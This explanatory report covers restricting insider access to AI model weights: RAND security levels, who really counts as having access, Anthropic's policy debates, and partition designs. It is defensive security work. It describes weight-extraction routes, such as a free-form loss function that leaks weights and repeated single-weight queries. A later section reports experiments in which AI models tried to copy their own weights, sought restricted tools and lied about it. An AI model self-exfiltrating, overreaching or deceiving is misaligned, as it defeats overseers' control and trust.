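# Restricting access to AI model weights as a defence against malicious insiders

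## What is being protected, and why are insiders a special problem?

Restricting access to model weights means setting up an AI developer's computer systems so that only a few employees can reach the complete files that make up a model. Advocates say that vetting, monitoring and supervision then cost less because they cover fewer people, and that a single employee who turns hostile, or an attacker who takes over one employee's account, can steal less.

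### Weights, copies and access

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they encode its abilities. The American research organisation RAND (2024) focused its study of AI security on weights because they are the product of all the expensive inputs to a model: computing power, data and algorithmic refinement. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model is much cheaper, at under half a cent per thousand tokens by RAND's estimate (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

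Anyone who holds a full copy of the weights also escapes the developer's control. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, explained that a developer cannot detect misuse of a copy running elsewhere by monitoring its public service, and that a thief can train away the model's refusals. A newer model will soon overtake the stolen one. This limits the commercial or strategic damage, though Nevo thought a theft could still save a rival years. It does much less to limit misuse, because a model that can help with something terrible keeps that ability after its successor arrives. Once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding particular copies achieves nothing.

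The files are large because a model has so many weights. A trillion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each take up two terabytes. When RAND wrote, some frontier models, meaning the most capable of their day, had already reached a terabyte or more, and RAND expected them to grow. Their size helps the defender because nobody can memorise a terabyte, and moving one across a network takes time and shows up in the traffic. Compression reduces this advantage somewhat, since models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight, which would shrink the two terabytes to 500 gigabytes.

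Research know-how is harder to confine than weights, because an engineer can carry a training technique out of the building in her head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that algorithmic insights live in code, documents, conversations and people, whereas a company can gather its weights on secured servers. Limiting access to a few people behind a strong boundary therefore suits weights better than ideas.

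Canonical weights are the authoritative, complete copies from which a company makes its working copies. A working copy may sit on the machines that answer customers' queries, or in a research environment where a team is fine-tuning the model (training it further for some purpose). The distinction helps a company keep track of its files, but a complete working copy is just as usable to a thief. RAND therefore lists stray, less secure copies as a separate route of attack. Its stricter recommendations call for a company to keep a few centrally managed copies, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and to require approval from several people, including a senior executive, before anyone makes another full copy.

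Reading the weights is also different from using them. Anyone who types a question into a chatbot uses the model's weights, but through an interface that takes in text and returns text. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it offered outsiders its most capable models through an API, a programming interface to a remote service, to keep the weights under control. It distributed weights only to Microsoft, its technology partner. A company can build similar interfaces for its own staff, but it has to be careful about what they return. RAND warned that even a function that returns a single weight on request can expose the whole model if someone runs it repeatedly.

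### Who counts as an insider

Definitions of *insider* vary. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Britain's National Protective Security Authority long used a similar definition, describing an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. In 2023 the authority widened this to anyone who has or once had authorised access or knowledge. The new definition includes every employee, and the authority calls the dangerous minority "insider threats".

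The older, narrower sense of "insider" is more useful for guarding weights, with one extension. An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, by choice or under coercion, or whose account someone else controls.

A malicious insider may act for money, out of grievance or for a cause. RAND stresses that recruiters can hide who they are and fit their story to the employee's beliefs. A recruiter might pose as a journalist to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or describe a plan to slow AI down to one who fears it is moving too fast. A well-resourced state can also train a candidate before the company hires them.

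Coercion works through threats of prison, violence or harm to relatives. A recruiter without such leverage can ask for a trivial favour, such as a copy of one file, and then threaten to report the employee unless they do larger favours.

An unwitting insider has done nothing disloyal, but an attacker has stolen their password or taken over their laptop and now acts under their name. There is no betrayal, which is central to Martin and Mercer's definition, but the company's servers receive the same commands from the same account as they would from a traitor. RAND therefore expects measures against disloyal staff to also work against outsiders who pose as staff.

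Most familiar security measures separate authorised people from everyone else, so they do little in any of these cases. A firewall blocks connections from outside the company network, but the insider works inside it. A login check confirms that the user is an authorised employee, or at least has that employee's credentials. Encryption protects the contents of a stolen disk, but the system decrypts the file for any user entitled to open it. Martin and Mercer add that insiders understand the organisation's security arrangements and may have authority over colleagues. To protect itself from authorised users, a company has to limit what their authorisation allows them to do.

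### Least privilege, need to know and compartments

*Least privilege* means each account has only the permissions its owner's work requires. In a bank, a teller can open her own cash drawer but not the vault. RAND includes the principle even at its lowest level of protection, with broad roles such as engineering or human resources. At the next level up, it expects the security team to keep removing permissions people no longer need.

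*Need to know* means having a reason to access a particular item at a particular time. A vault officer may be trustworthy and still have no reason to open a certain customer's deposit box today. Rank and a clean record don't give the officer a reason. For model weights, RAND recommends limiting the more flexible interfaces to people with a concrete need, and letting their permissions expire unless someone renews them.

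A *compartment* is a set of systems and data with its own list of authorised people and a controlled boundary. The vault is a compartment because it has walls, a staff list, and a door where a guard can check what people carry out. The guard adds protection that permissions alone do not, because the check applies even to people on the list.

### RAND's Security Levels

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to build a five-level scale of protection. Each Security Level (SL) corresponds to a class of attacker and has a benchmark, the minimum set of measures that RAND estimates would stop that class. The levels are cumulative. RAND offers the benchmarks as a guide for security teams, not as a compliance standard.

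| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some measures added for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access control, access logs, best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists making a moderate effort | Storage on servers only, never on laptops; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed copies; interfaces that resist copying; caps on the number of people with access |
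| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND's scale covers insiders only from SL3 up, although RAND describes them as one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. In 2024, RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5. Later work builds on the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a parallel set of levels for algorithmic insights, and the draft SL5 Standard places weights in an isolated part of the network called the Weight Enclave.

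RAND (2024) also listed urgent priorities for frontier developers, most of them feasible within about a year. Several concern insiders, including programmes to detect insider threats and interfaces hardened against theft of the weights. RAND also recommended centralising all copies of the weights on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems, and reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights. Centralising has to come first, because authorising fewer people does little if untracked copies exist elsewhere. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in August 2024 that hundreds of people had access even at the companies he thought took security most seriously.

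The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how far to cut that number. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others called such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The SL3 benchmark caps the number of people who can copy the weights at 20 and sets looser caps for more constrained kinds of access.

### The argument in four premises

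The case for restricting access rests on four premises:

1. Most staff do not need to read the weights.
2. Systems can enforce that restriction.
3. Many personnel controls cost money per head.
4. A person can take only what their access and the boundary allow.

The claim about cost follows from premises 1, 2 and 3. If most employees can work without reading the weights, and the systems reliably stop them from reading them, then the company can reserve its most expensive checks for the employees who still have access. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, for example, every employee gets a background check, but only people with access to the weights or other sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months.

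Premise 1 is true of a company that has built restricted interfaces to its model weights, but doubtful for one that has not. RAND holds that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights. Nevo nonetheless conceded that companies "genuinely do in some sense need hundreds of people" to have access, including model developers, infrastructure engineers and researchers who study the inner workings of models. He reconciled the two claims by proposing that these people do most of their work through restricted interfaces. In 2024, much popular software for debugging and studying models still gave users the full weights.

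The claim about theft follows from premises 2 and 4, provided that the systems limit what each person *still on the list* can do alone. Premise 1 does not establish that limit, because it concerns the people the company has removed, who can now take little or nothing. Those who stay can take as much as before unless the company also changes their access or the boundary around it.

Two terms keep these mechanisms apart. *Narrowing* is reducing the number of people who can reach the weights. *Splitting* is dividing assets or authority so that no remaining person can take everything alone. The difference shows in a group of ten:

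- Ten people who can each copy the whole file are a narrowed group, but each can still take everything.
- Ten people who can copy the file only when two of them approve are a narrowed group with split authority, and none of them can take it alone.

Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation that illustrates the effect of narrowing access alone. If 50 people have full read access, the company is 98 per cent confident in each of them, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.98^50). Nevo called the estimate "somewhat simplistic", and the 98 per cent is an assumption rather than a measurement. On the same assumptions, cutting the group to ten greatly reduces the chance of a leak, to about 18 per cent. It does not reduce the *blast radius*, the most that a company can lose if one person or one account turns hostile, because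 each of the ten could still take the whole model.

Nevo drew the same distinction when he discussed bribery and extortion. He recommended giving fewer people access to the weights, and separately suggested that no single person, or even small group, should have the kind of access that would let them steal the weights.

Requiring two people to approve a copy of the weights works better when fewer people are authorised to give approval. If any two authorised people can approve a copy, a thief among them needs one willing partner. There are 499,500 possible pairs in a group of 1,000, but only 45 in a group of ten.

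## Who can really reach the weights?

All of these calculations start from a headcount. Counting only the people whom the company has authorised to read the weights may leave out others who could obtain a copy. For example, an administrator may be able to add herself to the authorised list, and an engineer at a cloud company may maintain the machines that run the model.

### Indirect routes

Administrators maintain the list of authorised readers. They grant and withdraw permissions, reset passwords and manage other people's accounts. An administrator without permission to read the weights may still be able to grant it to herself or someone else. In practice, then, the people who can reach the weights include those who can edit the list as well as those on it.

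Engineers may also have access to the weights through code that runs on the same machines. To answer queries, a program has to load the model's weights into the chips' memory and read them. Other programs on those machines handle monitoring, scheduling and updates. The people who write and install this software may never open a weights file, but their code may run with enough privileges to read one.

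Many of those people work for other organisations. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said that the software used to train models depends on many outside packages, and that the firmware of GPUs, the chips that run most large models, usually goes unaudited. He also described the attack on the software company SolarWinds to show how far an attacker can get through one supplier. From 2019, a group thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service tampered with the company's updates. About 18,000 organisations installed them, and the attackers chose more than 200 for further intrusion, including Microsoft and several US government departments. By one estimate, the attackers had undetected access for about 14 months.

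When weights are encrypted, anyone who can access both the encrypted file and a decryption key has the weights. Some hardware prevents people from accessing the key. In *confidential computing*, as Nevo explained it, a protected environment, often a separate chip, holds the key and decrypts the weights only for code with an approved digital signature. The people who can sign code then matter as much as key-holders did before.

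Technicians in a data centre install, repair and remove the machines. What they could obtain depends on how well the hardware protects its contents from someone with physical access. Nevo said in August 2024 that Nvidia's H100 was the only GPU that supported confidential computing, and that Nvidia had excluded physical attacks from the threats it was meant to resist. If the developer rents its machines, the technicians work for a cloud provider, as do the administrators who manage the software layers beneath the developer's own.

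Outside evaluators need some access to test a model for dangerous abilities. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts and used a scale with three levels of access:

- At AL1, evaluators can put questions to the model and read its answers.
- At AL2, they also see part of its workings, such as the probabilities behind each word, and may be able to fine-tune it.
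- At AL3, they have full access to the weights, the architecture and the training data.

Hurel and colleagues judge that the third level of access, AL3, probably allows the most accurate assessment of risk, and developers are under some pressure to offer it. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, including to a model's internal components where appropriate. An evaluator can have AL3 access without holding a copy of the weights if she studies them on the developer's servers. If the developer sends the file to her organisation, that organisation's administrators, engineers and technicians might also release it, and the developer doesn't manage any of them.

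Meta took that risk in February 2023, when it distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, weights included, soon appeared on the public file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure because Meta did not intend to publish the model. They also warn that with any outside access, an evaluator's permissions may stay active after the work ends, and an attacker may steal the evaluator's credentials.

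Some customers hold copies of the weights too. OpenAI had given its weights to Microsoft by 2023. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) reports that AI models now run on classified networks of the US Department of War. Because these networks are closed, the models' weights are presumably stored on them, where network administrators can reach them.

### A rule for counting

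A workable definition of the *high-access population* is everyone who could extract a full copy of the weights without another person's consent. This includes an administrator who can approve her own access, even if she has never done so, but not a researcher who uses the model all day only through an interface that cannot release the weights.

The rule works only if consent is real. A reviewer who approves a long software change without understanding it has not agreed to whatever the change does. A subordinate who cannot refuse the chief executive's orders is not much of a check on him either. The chief executive may therefore count as someone who can reach the weights, even if he has never logged in to the servers concerned.

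The rule also excludes some kinds of theft. Hurel and colleagues include *distillation*, which means training an imitation on the original model's answers, in their definition of model theft. Any customer can attempt this without access to the weights, and counting every customer would make the number useless for deciding whom to vet.

An invented company shows how far the count can differ from the list:

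| Group | People | Does anyone else have to consent? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers authorised to read the full weights | 12 | No | 12 |
| Administrators who can edit the access list | 5 | No | 5 |
| Engineers who can change software on the machines that run the model | 30 | No | 30 |
| Key-holders who can also reach the encrypted files | 3 | No | 3 |
| Cloud provider's administrators with control of those machines | 4 | No | 4 |
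| Evaluator's staff who can reach a copy sent to them | 6 | No | 6 |
| Engineers who can request temporary access | 80 | Yes, for every request | 0 |
| **Total** | **140** | | **60** |

The company's list has 12 names, but 60 people could release the weights without anyone's help. On the assumptions Nevo used (98 per cent confidence in each person, with independent decisions), the chance of at least one leak is about 22 per cent for 12 people and 70 per cent for 60. If the company required a second engineer to check every software change properly, 30 of the 60 could no longer release the weights alone, and the chance would fall to about 45 per cent without removing any access from the people on the original list.

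Public statements about real companies are much less precise than this. Nevo's figure of hundreds of people dates from August 2024, and he declined to discuss any company by name. He was counting people with access to the weights, which may leave out some who could reach them indirectly. In May 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, mentioned a "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of stealing a model, but did not give the number.

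### Anthropic's two kinds of insider

The phrase comes from a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework that ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. One set of safeguards is the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

In version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May 2025, Anthropic undertook to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal its weights. Its list of attackers in scope included criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". A footnote then divided the risk from insiders in two:

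- *Basic insider risk* comes from an insider who has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
- *Sophisticated insider risk* comes from an insider who has persistent access to those systems, or who can request time-limited access.

Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insider risk, but excluded sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state from the standard. Before this update, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

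The standard therefore covered employees who would have to break into the relevant systems before they could steal anything, but not those who already had access or could request it. The labels "basic" and "sophisticated" are misleading because the definitions depend on access rather than skill. A skilled hacker in the sales department is a basic insider if she has no access to the relevant systems, while a new engineer who is allowed to request access is a sophisticated one.

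Anthropic's second category matches the high-access population more closely than a list of authorised readers would. It covers systems as well as files, so it includes engineers who work on the machines without opening the weights. It is too wide in that it includes people who can request access but may still need a colleague to approve the request. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included this approval step, according to its online policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The category may also be too narrow, since an administrator who can grant access to others might have no access herself.

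Anthropic justified the exclusion by looking at the two abilities that would make a model need ASL-3 protection. The first is significantly helping people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reasoned that this danger arises when large numbers of users have an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. A few employees capable of theft would not change the risk much.

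The second is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The main threat there is that AI systems sabotage the company from within, which generally does not require stealing weights.

The reasoning about weapons has a gap, because even a small number of potential thieves can lead to many users if one of them publishes the weights. After LLaMA appeared on BitTorrent, anyone could download it. A developer also cannot recall a published file, whereas it can fix a jailbreak in a model it still controls. The exclusion is sound only if an employee with access is very unlikely to leak the weights. That may be true of Anthropic's staff, but the company published no estimate, and Nevo's calculation suggests that the chance of a leak grows quickly with the size of the group.

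### Do a cloud provider's staff count?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude from their own data centres. In a post on the web forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this arrangement conflicts with version 2.2 of the policy. His case had four steps:

1. Anthropic undertook to resist corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for teams at its cloud partners.
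2. Customers can use Claude in many of the partners' regions, so copies of the weights probably sit in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at a partner could give an espionage team physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights.

Habryka did not think Anthropic reckless for using these data centres. His complaint was that its written commitment promised more than it could deliver.

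Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did elsewhere. He would not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton said in a later email that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the objection.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He thought it natural to call a partner's staff insiders if they have authorised access, citing a definition from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. He argued that Anthropic has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. He also doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners.

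Habryka answered that the five to 15 people he had consulted took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees or at most its contractors. On that reading, he and they expected the sophisticated group to number 50 to 100. On Karnofsky's reading, Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000. Both figures are outsiders' guesses, and they differ mostly because they count different people. Karnofsky disputed the larger one. He expected people outside Anthropic to be a minority of the group, and did not believe that thousands of partners' staff had authorised access to the weights.

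The two men were using different definitions of access. The footnote specifies access to a system that processes weights, which a technician who services a server has, even though nobody has authorised him to read the weights. Later in the exchange Karnofsky said he had been thinking of authorised access and did not know why Anthropic had worded the footnote differently. His impression was that the company was highly protected against partners' employees who had only physical access, though he added that the judgement was not his to make.

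If the standard covers technicians without authorisation, Anthropic's compliance depends on whether they can be stopped, which is the fourth step of Habryka's argument. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its operators, however senior, can read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long history of defeating hardware protections. He added that Anthropic had itself published a paper on the measures data centres would need to guard against such access, and that most of these measures were not yet standard practice.

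Nevo's remark about the H100 supports Habryka's doubts about the chips, at least as they were in 2024. NCC Group's review is evidence against the simpler fear that any cloud administrator can log in and copy a customer's files. Under the counting rule, a technician who could defeat the hardware on his own counts, but an administrator whom the system reliably shuts out does not.

It is safer to count each partner as at least one person who could act alone, even though Habryka's scenario needs an executive and a team and so seems to fall outside the rule. The team would be acting on the executive's orders, and consent inside one chain of command is a weak check. Habryka did not consider such a theft likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50 per cent, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at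 about 6 per cent.

He suggested that Anthropic either write an explicit exception for major cloud providers or stop calling their staff "insiders". Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version.

### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic replaced its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. In version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), effective 8 July 2026, the company plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which it first put in place while sophisticated insiders were out of scope.

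Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further once AI systems can automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. They say a developer should then be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls or monitoring that apply to every employee and contractor, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. These are largely the people the 2025 footnote left out. The recommendation also covers more than theft, since an insider could misuse lightly restricted internal tools or alter a model without permission.

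Anthropic's wording does not settle Habryka's question. Anthropic refers to "employees and other insiders" in one place and "employees and contractors" in another, and a cloud technician could fall under the first phrase but not the second. Anthropic also advises that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, the threat model would no longer include them as rivals, whatever Anthropic meant by "insider".

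### AI agents as holders of access

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. Like an employee, it needs credentials to do so. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. That figure includes every agent on the platform, and far fewer may have any route to the weights.

Software that holds credentials was a security problem before agents became common. Hurel and colleagues describe a case from August 2025 in which attackers stole access tokens from a chatbot that businesses had connected to Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. The attackers used the tokens to take large volumes of those businesses' data.

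An agent that uses the permissions of the engineer who started it doesn't add to the number of people who can reach the weights, because the engineer could already do what it does. But an agent with its own permissions can add many people. If it can copy the weights and 200 employees can give it instructions, some of those employees may be able to obtain a copy they could not have reached themselves. The company has to count them as having access unless limits on the agent's permissions, or a second person's approval, reliably prevent them from obtaining a copy.

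It is harder to decide whether the agent itself counts as an insider. Pistillo, Stix and their co-authors, from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argue that it poses the same kind of risk as a human insider. In their account, insider risk combines authorised access with actions that can do damage, whether deliberate or not. They find that most existing rules for managing this risk refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so programmes built on those rules may not cover AI models.

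Pistillo and colleagues' memorandum is about government deployments, but some of the behaviour it cites is directly relevant to protecting weights. In experiments, models have tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, sought access to restricted tools without permission, and lied about what they had done. These were controlled and often adversarial tests, and the memorandum acknowledges that models may not act the same way in ordinary use. It nonetheless calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people.

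Counting each AI agent as a separate employee goes too far. Employees make largely separate decisions, which is why Nevo could multiply their probabilities. If the same method applied to 30,000 agents, with 99.99 per cent confidence that each would not leak the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95 per cent. But agents that run the same model share its dispositions. If the model would never copy its weights, 30,000 instances are hardly more dangerous than one. If it would copy them in some rare situation, running more instances makes it more likely that one will meet that situation, and several may then act alike.

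It is better to count each combination of a model and a set of permissions once, and to record separately how many instances run with it. Testing a model also differs from vetting staff, because the company can learn something about every instance from one thorough examination. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in conditions close to their actual use, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that still work if a model evades both the testing and the monitoring.

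Anthropic has accepted part of this argument. In version 3.4 of its policy, it plans to keep central logs of all critical AI-development work and have AI analyse them for, among other things, concerning behaviour by insiders. It describes insiders as "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Under the counting rule, however, an agent's approval does not count as a second person's consent. If an engineer can copy the weights with only the approval of an agent she directs, she can still act alone and so stays in the count.

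## How is access to the weights partitioned?

The invented company counted above has 12 names on its access list and 60 people who could release the weights alone. To bring the second number down, it has to change the systems that hold the weights. The work usually goes in this order:

1. Find every copy of the weights and record it.
2. Move the copies worth keeping onto a few closely monitored systems.
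3. Give most staff an interface that returns the model's outputs and never its weights.
4. Keep the decryption keys apart from the encrypted files.
5. Grant any remaining direct access for a limited time.

### Finding and centralising the copies

Copies of the weights build up through ordinary work. A training run saves the model at intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of progress. Researchers copy the file to another server to fine-tune it, engineers make a compressed version that is cheaper to run, and backup software copies all of these again. RAND's SL2 benchmark takes into account that the company's network may hold copies nobody is tracking. It calls for either technical measures to prevent unauthorised copying or regular searches of the network for unauthorised copies.

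The company can keep a lasting record of the copies found in the search by listing them in a register. A useful entry would give a copy's location, its purpose, the people who can reach it and its deletion date. The register also has to cover incomplete and compressed copies. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights of a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. A quarter of a 2-terabyte model, compressed from 16 bits per weight to 4, takes up 125 gigabytes, so a search that looks only for 2-terabyte files would miss it.

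After the search, the company deletes the copies it doesn't need and moves the others to dedicated machines. At SL3, RAND wants machines that store weights or keys not to be used for less secure work or shared with other organisations. A company that uses a cloud provider should choose a network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud, over the standard service. Dedicated machines also reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, because engineers who maintain unrelated software no longer have access to the machines that store them.

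### Interfaces that return outputs

Most staff need a model's answers or test scores, not the file itself. At SL3, RAND therefore rules out direct read access even for authorised users, unless they work under conditions that make copying difficult. It offers three designs:

- **Vetted functions.** Staff can call only functions that the security team has judged hard to abuse. For ordinary use, text goes in and text comes out.
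- **Free code with little output.** Researchers can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server releases results very slowly, for example at 400 kilobytes an hour.
- **An isolated room.** Engineers can read the weights freely on a computer with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

Fine-tuning is harder to fit into the first design because it changes the weights. RAND suggests two functions for trusted researchers. The first runs an input through the model and returns its final layer's output. The researcher compares this output with the one she wanted and calculates *gradients*, numbers that describe how the output should change. The second takes those gradients and works backwards through the model, returning gradients for the input. The server can then adjust the weights without showing them to her.

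Making such an interface slightly more flexible can make it insecure. Fine-tuning relies on a *loss function*, a formula that scores how far the model is from the desired behaviour. RAND warns that an engineer who can supply any formula and see the score can easily extract the weights. A loss function may legitimately refer to the weights, for instance to penalise very large ones, so one way would be to write a formula whose score is the first weight, record it, and then do the same for each of the others.

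The second and third designs are for people whose questions can't be predicted. Their safety depends on the boundary around the workspace, since the code inside can do anything. The isolated room works because people can take very little information out in their heads or on paper. RAND considers it promising for the most flexible work, but more expensive than the other two designs and harder to extend to many people.

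Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends the same mixture of vetted interfaces, output limits and isolated networks, and stresses that interfaces for insiders need hardening too. It adds a second purpose, stopping one person from altering the weights. An interface that prevents copying may still let a single researcher fine-tune a hidden behaviour into the model.

### Keys and temporary access

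Reading encrypted weights requires both the file and a key, so a company can put different people in charge of each. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, all keys are stored in a key management system, a service that keeps them in protected form. Separating keys from files removes storage and backup staff from the high-access population, because they can't read the files they handle.

The separation ends on the machines that run the model, which need the file and the key together.

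Key recovery is another weak point, because an administrator who can issue a replacement for a lost key can also issue one to herself. At SL5, RAND's solution is to have no recovery system, so data encrypted under a lost key are permanently lost. A company that adopts this rule needs to be very confident in how it handles keys, because a mistake could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

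The last step is to end standing access. At SL3, RAND recommends that every permission lapse unless someone renews it. In a typical system, an engineer describes the task and a colleague approves it. The system then issues a credential that works for a few hours and records what the engineer does with it.

Suppose 20 engineers each need access to the weights for four hours a month, at unrelated times, and have it only during those hours. At a random moment, the chance that at least one of them has access is about one in ten. Limiting access in this way helps against an outsider who has stolen an account and has to act quickly, but much less against a patient insider, who can wait for a genuine task. An engineer with temporary access therefore still counts as someone who can reach the weights, unless a colleague has to approve each request.

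### RAND's benchmarks from SL3 to SL5

The building blocks become stricter as the expected attacker becomes more capable. The levels are cumulative, so the caps on numbers at SL3 also apply at SL4 and SL5.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the weights are** | A few centrally managed locations | Setups physically separate from the outside world, with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that cannot output the weights |
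| **How people reach them** | Vetted functions, free code with capped output, or an isolated room | Simple, special-purpose hardware on every outside connection | In person on the isolated network; through the tamper-proof devices for production use |
| **Who may do so** | 100 people for free code with capped output, 50 for direct access on an isolated network, 20 for making copies | No individual or pair can physically enter without further approval | Nobody may interact with the system alone |

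At SL4, the boundary may enclose a single device or a whole data centre. If it encloses the data centre, the company's own offices are outside it, and RAND restricts traffic between the data centre and those offices in the same way as traffic with outside parties. RAND suspects a standard cloud service could not meet SL4.

The caps of 100, 50 and 20 do not measure the high-access population. The 50 people in the isolated room, for example, can read every weight, but none of them can leave with a copy if the checks at the door work. RAND still limits their number because it plans for controls to fail. It requires two independent layers of security at SL3, each of which should hold even if the other fails, four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an interface has a flaw, a short list of users limits how many people could exploit it.

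The tamper-proof devices at SL5 would come closest to removing human access to the weights altogether. RAND bases them on the *hardware security module*, a sealed device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without revealing them. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, have long protected their most important keys this way. A version for AI would hold the weights and could run and fine-tune the model. It would have no function that outputs the weights, so no employee, however senior, could read a production copy. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device. It had not settled how much freedom researchers could have in fine-tuning, or how a company could copy weights to more devices when demand rises.

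### Weight Enclaves in the draft SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public design for a partition in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which they wrote for the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit group, founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The preliminary draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of that level.

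Thiergart and colleagues propose an outer area, the SL5 Network, that contains inner areas called Weight Enclaves. The network has no connection to the internet, but it can span several sites, including city offices, joined by encrypted links. The enclaves hold the company's *covered models*, the ones it has decided need SL5 protection, and every system that reads those models' weights. Training, fine-tuning, inference (running the model to get answers) and mechanistic interpretability (tracing how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour) therefore take place inside the enclaves. Lower-risk models, and systems that do not need direct access to the covered weights, stay in the outer network.

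Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model gives wrong answers to a certain kind of question. At a company with open access to the weights, she loads them into a notebook, a program that lets her run code a few lines at a time. She looks at what happens inside the model as it answers, changes a line of code, and looks again. She may do this a hundred times a day.

The draft prohibits interactive coding inside a Weight Enclave, so a researcher has to write the whole analysis in advance, perhaps after trying it on a smaller model in the outer network, and submit it for testing. If the result raises a new question, she submits another program. The ban slows her work, but it also prevents her, or anyone who has stolen her account, from copying the weights by typing a few commands.

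The machines in the enclave run only programs that have passed testing and been cryptographically signed, so users can't simply add a familiar package or a quick fix. Popular packages often depend on dozens of others, any of which could give an attacker a way in. Thiergart and colleagues want an enclave to contain only the software it needs.

Each enclave has to fit within one physical facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. A researcher therefore cannot extend a training run to a second data centre if the first runs short of chips. Transfers that exceed the limit on an enclave's outgoing traffic have to travel on encrypted physical media. One speculative solution in the draft is for separate sites to train together by exchanging updates on such media once a day. The effect on training across several sites is one of the draft's main open questions.

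The rules for AI-run experiments are looser. A covered model has to run inside an enclave, because its weights are there, but the code it writes can run in the outer network without a full human review. There, a confined environment with few privileges lets the code train and test small models quickly but not read the covered weights. If the researcher wants an AI agent to examine the covered model's internals, the agent's code has to go through the same testing and signing as her own.

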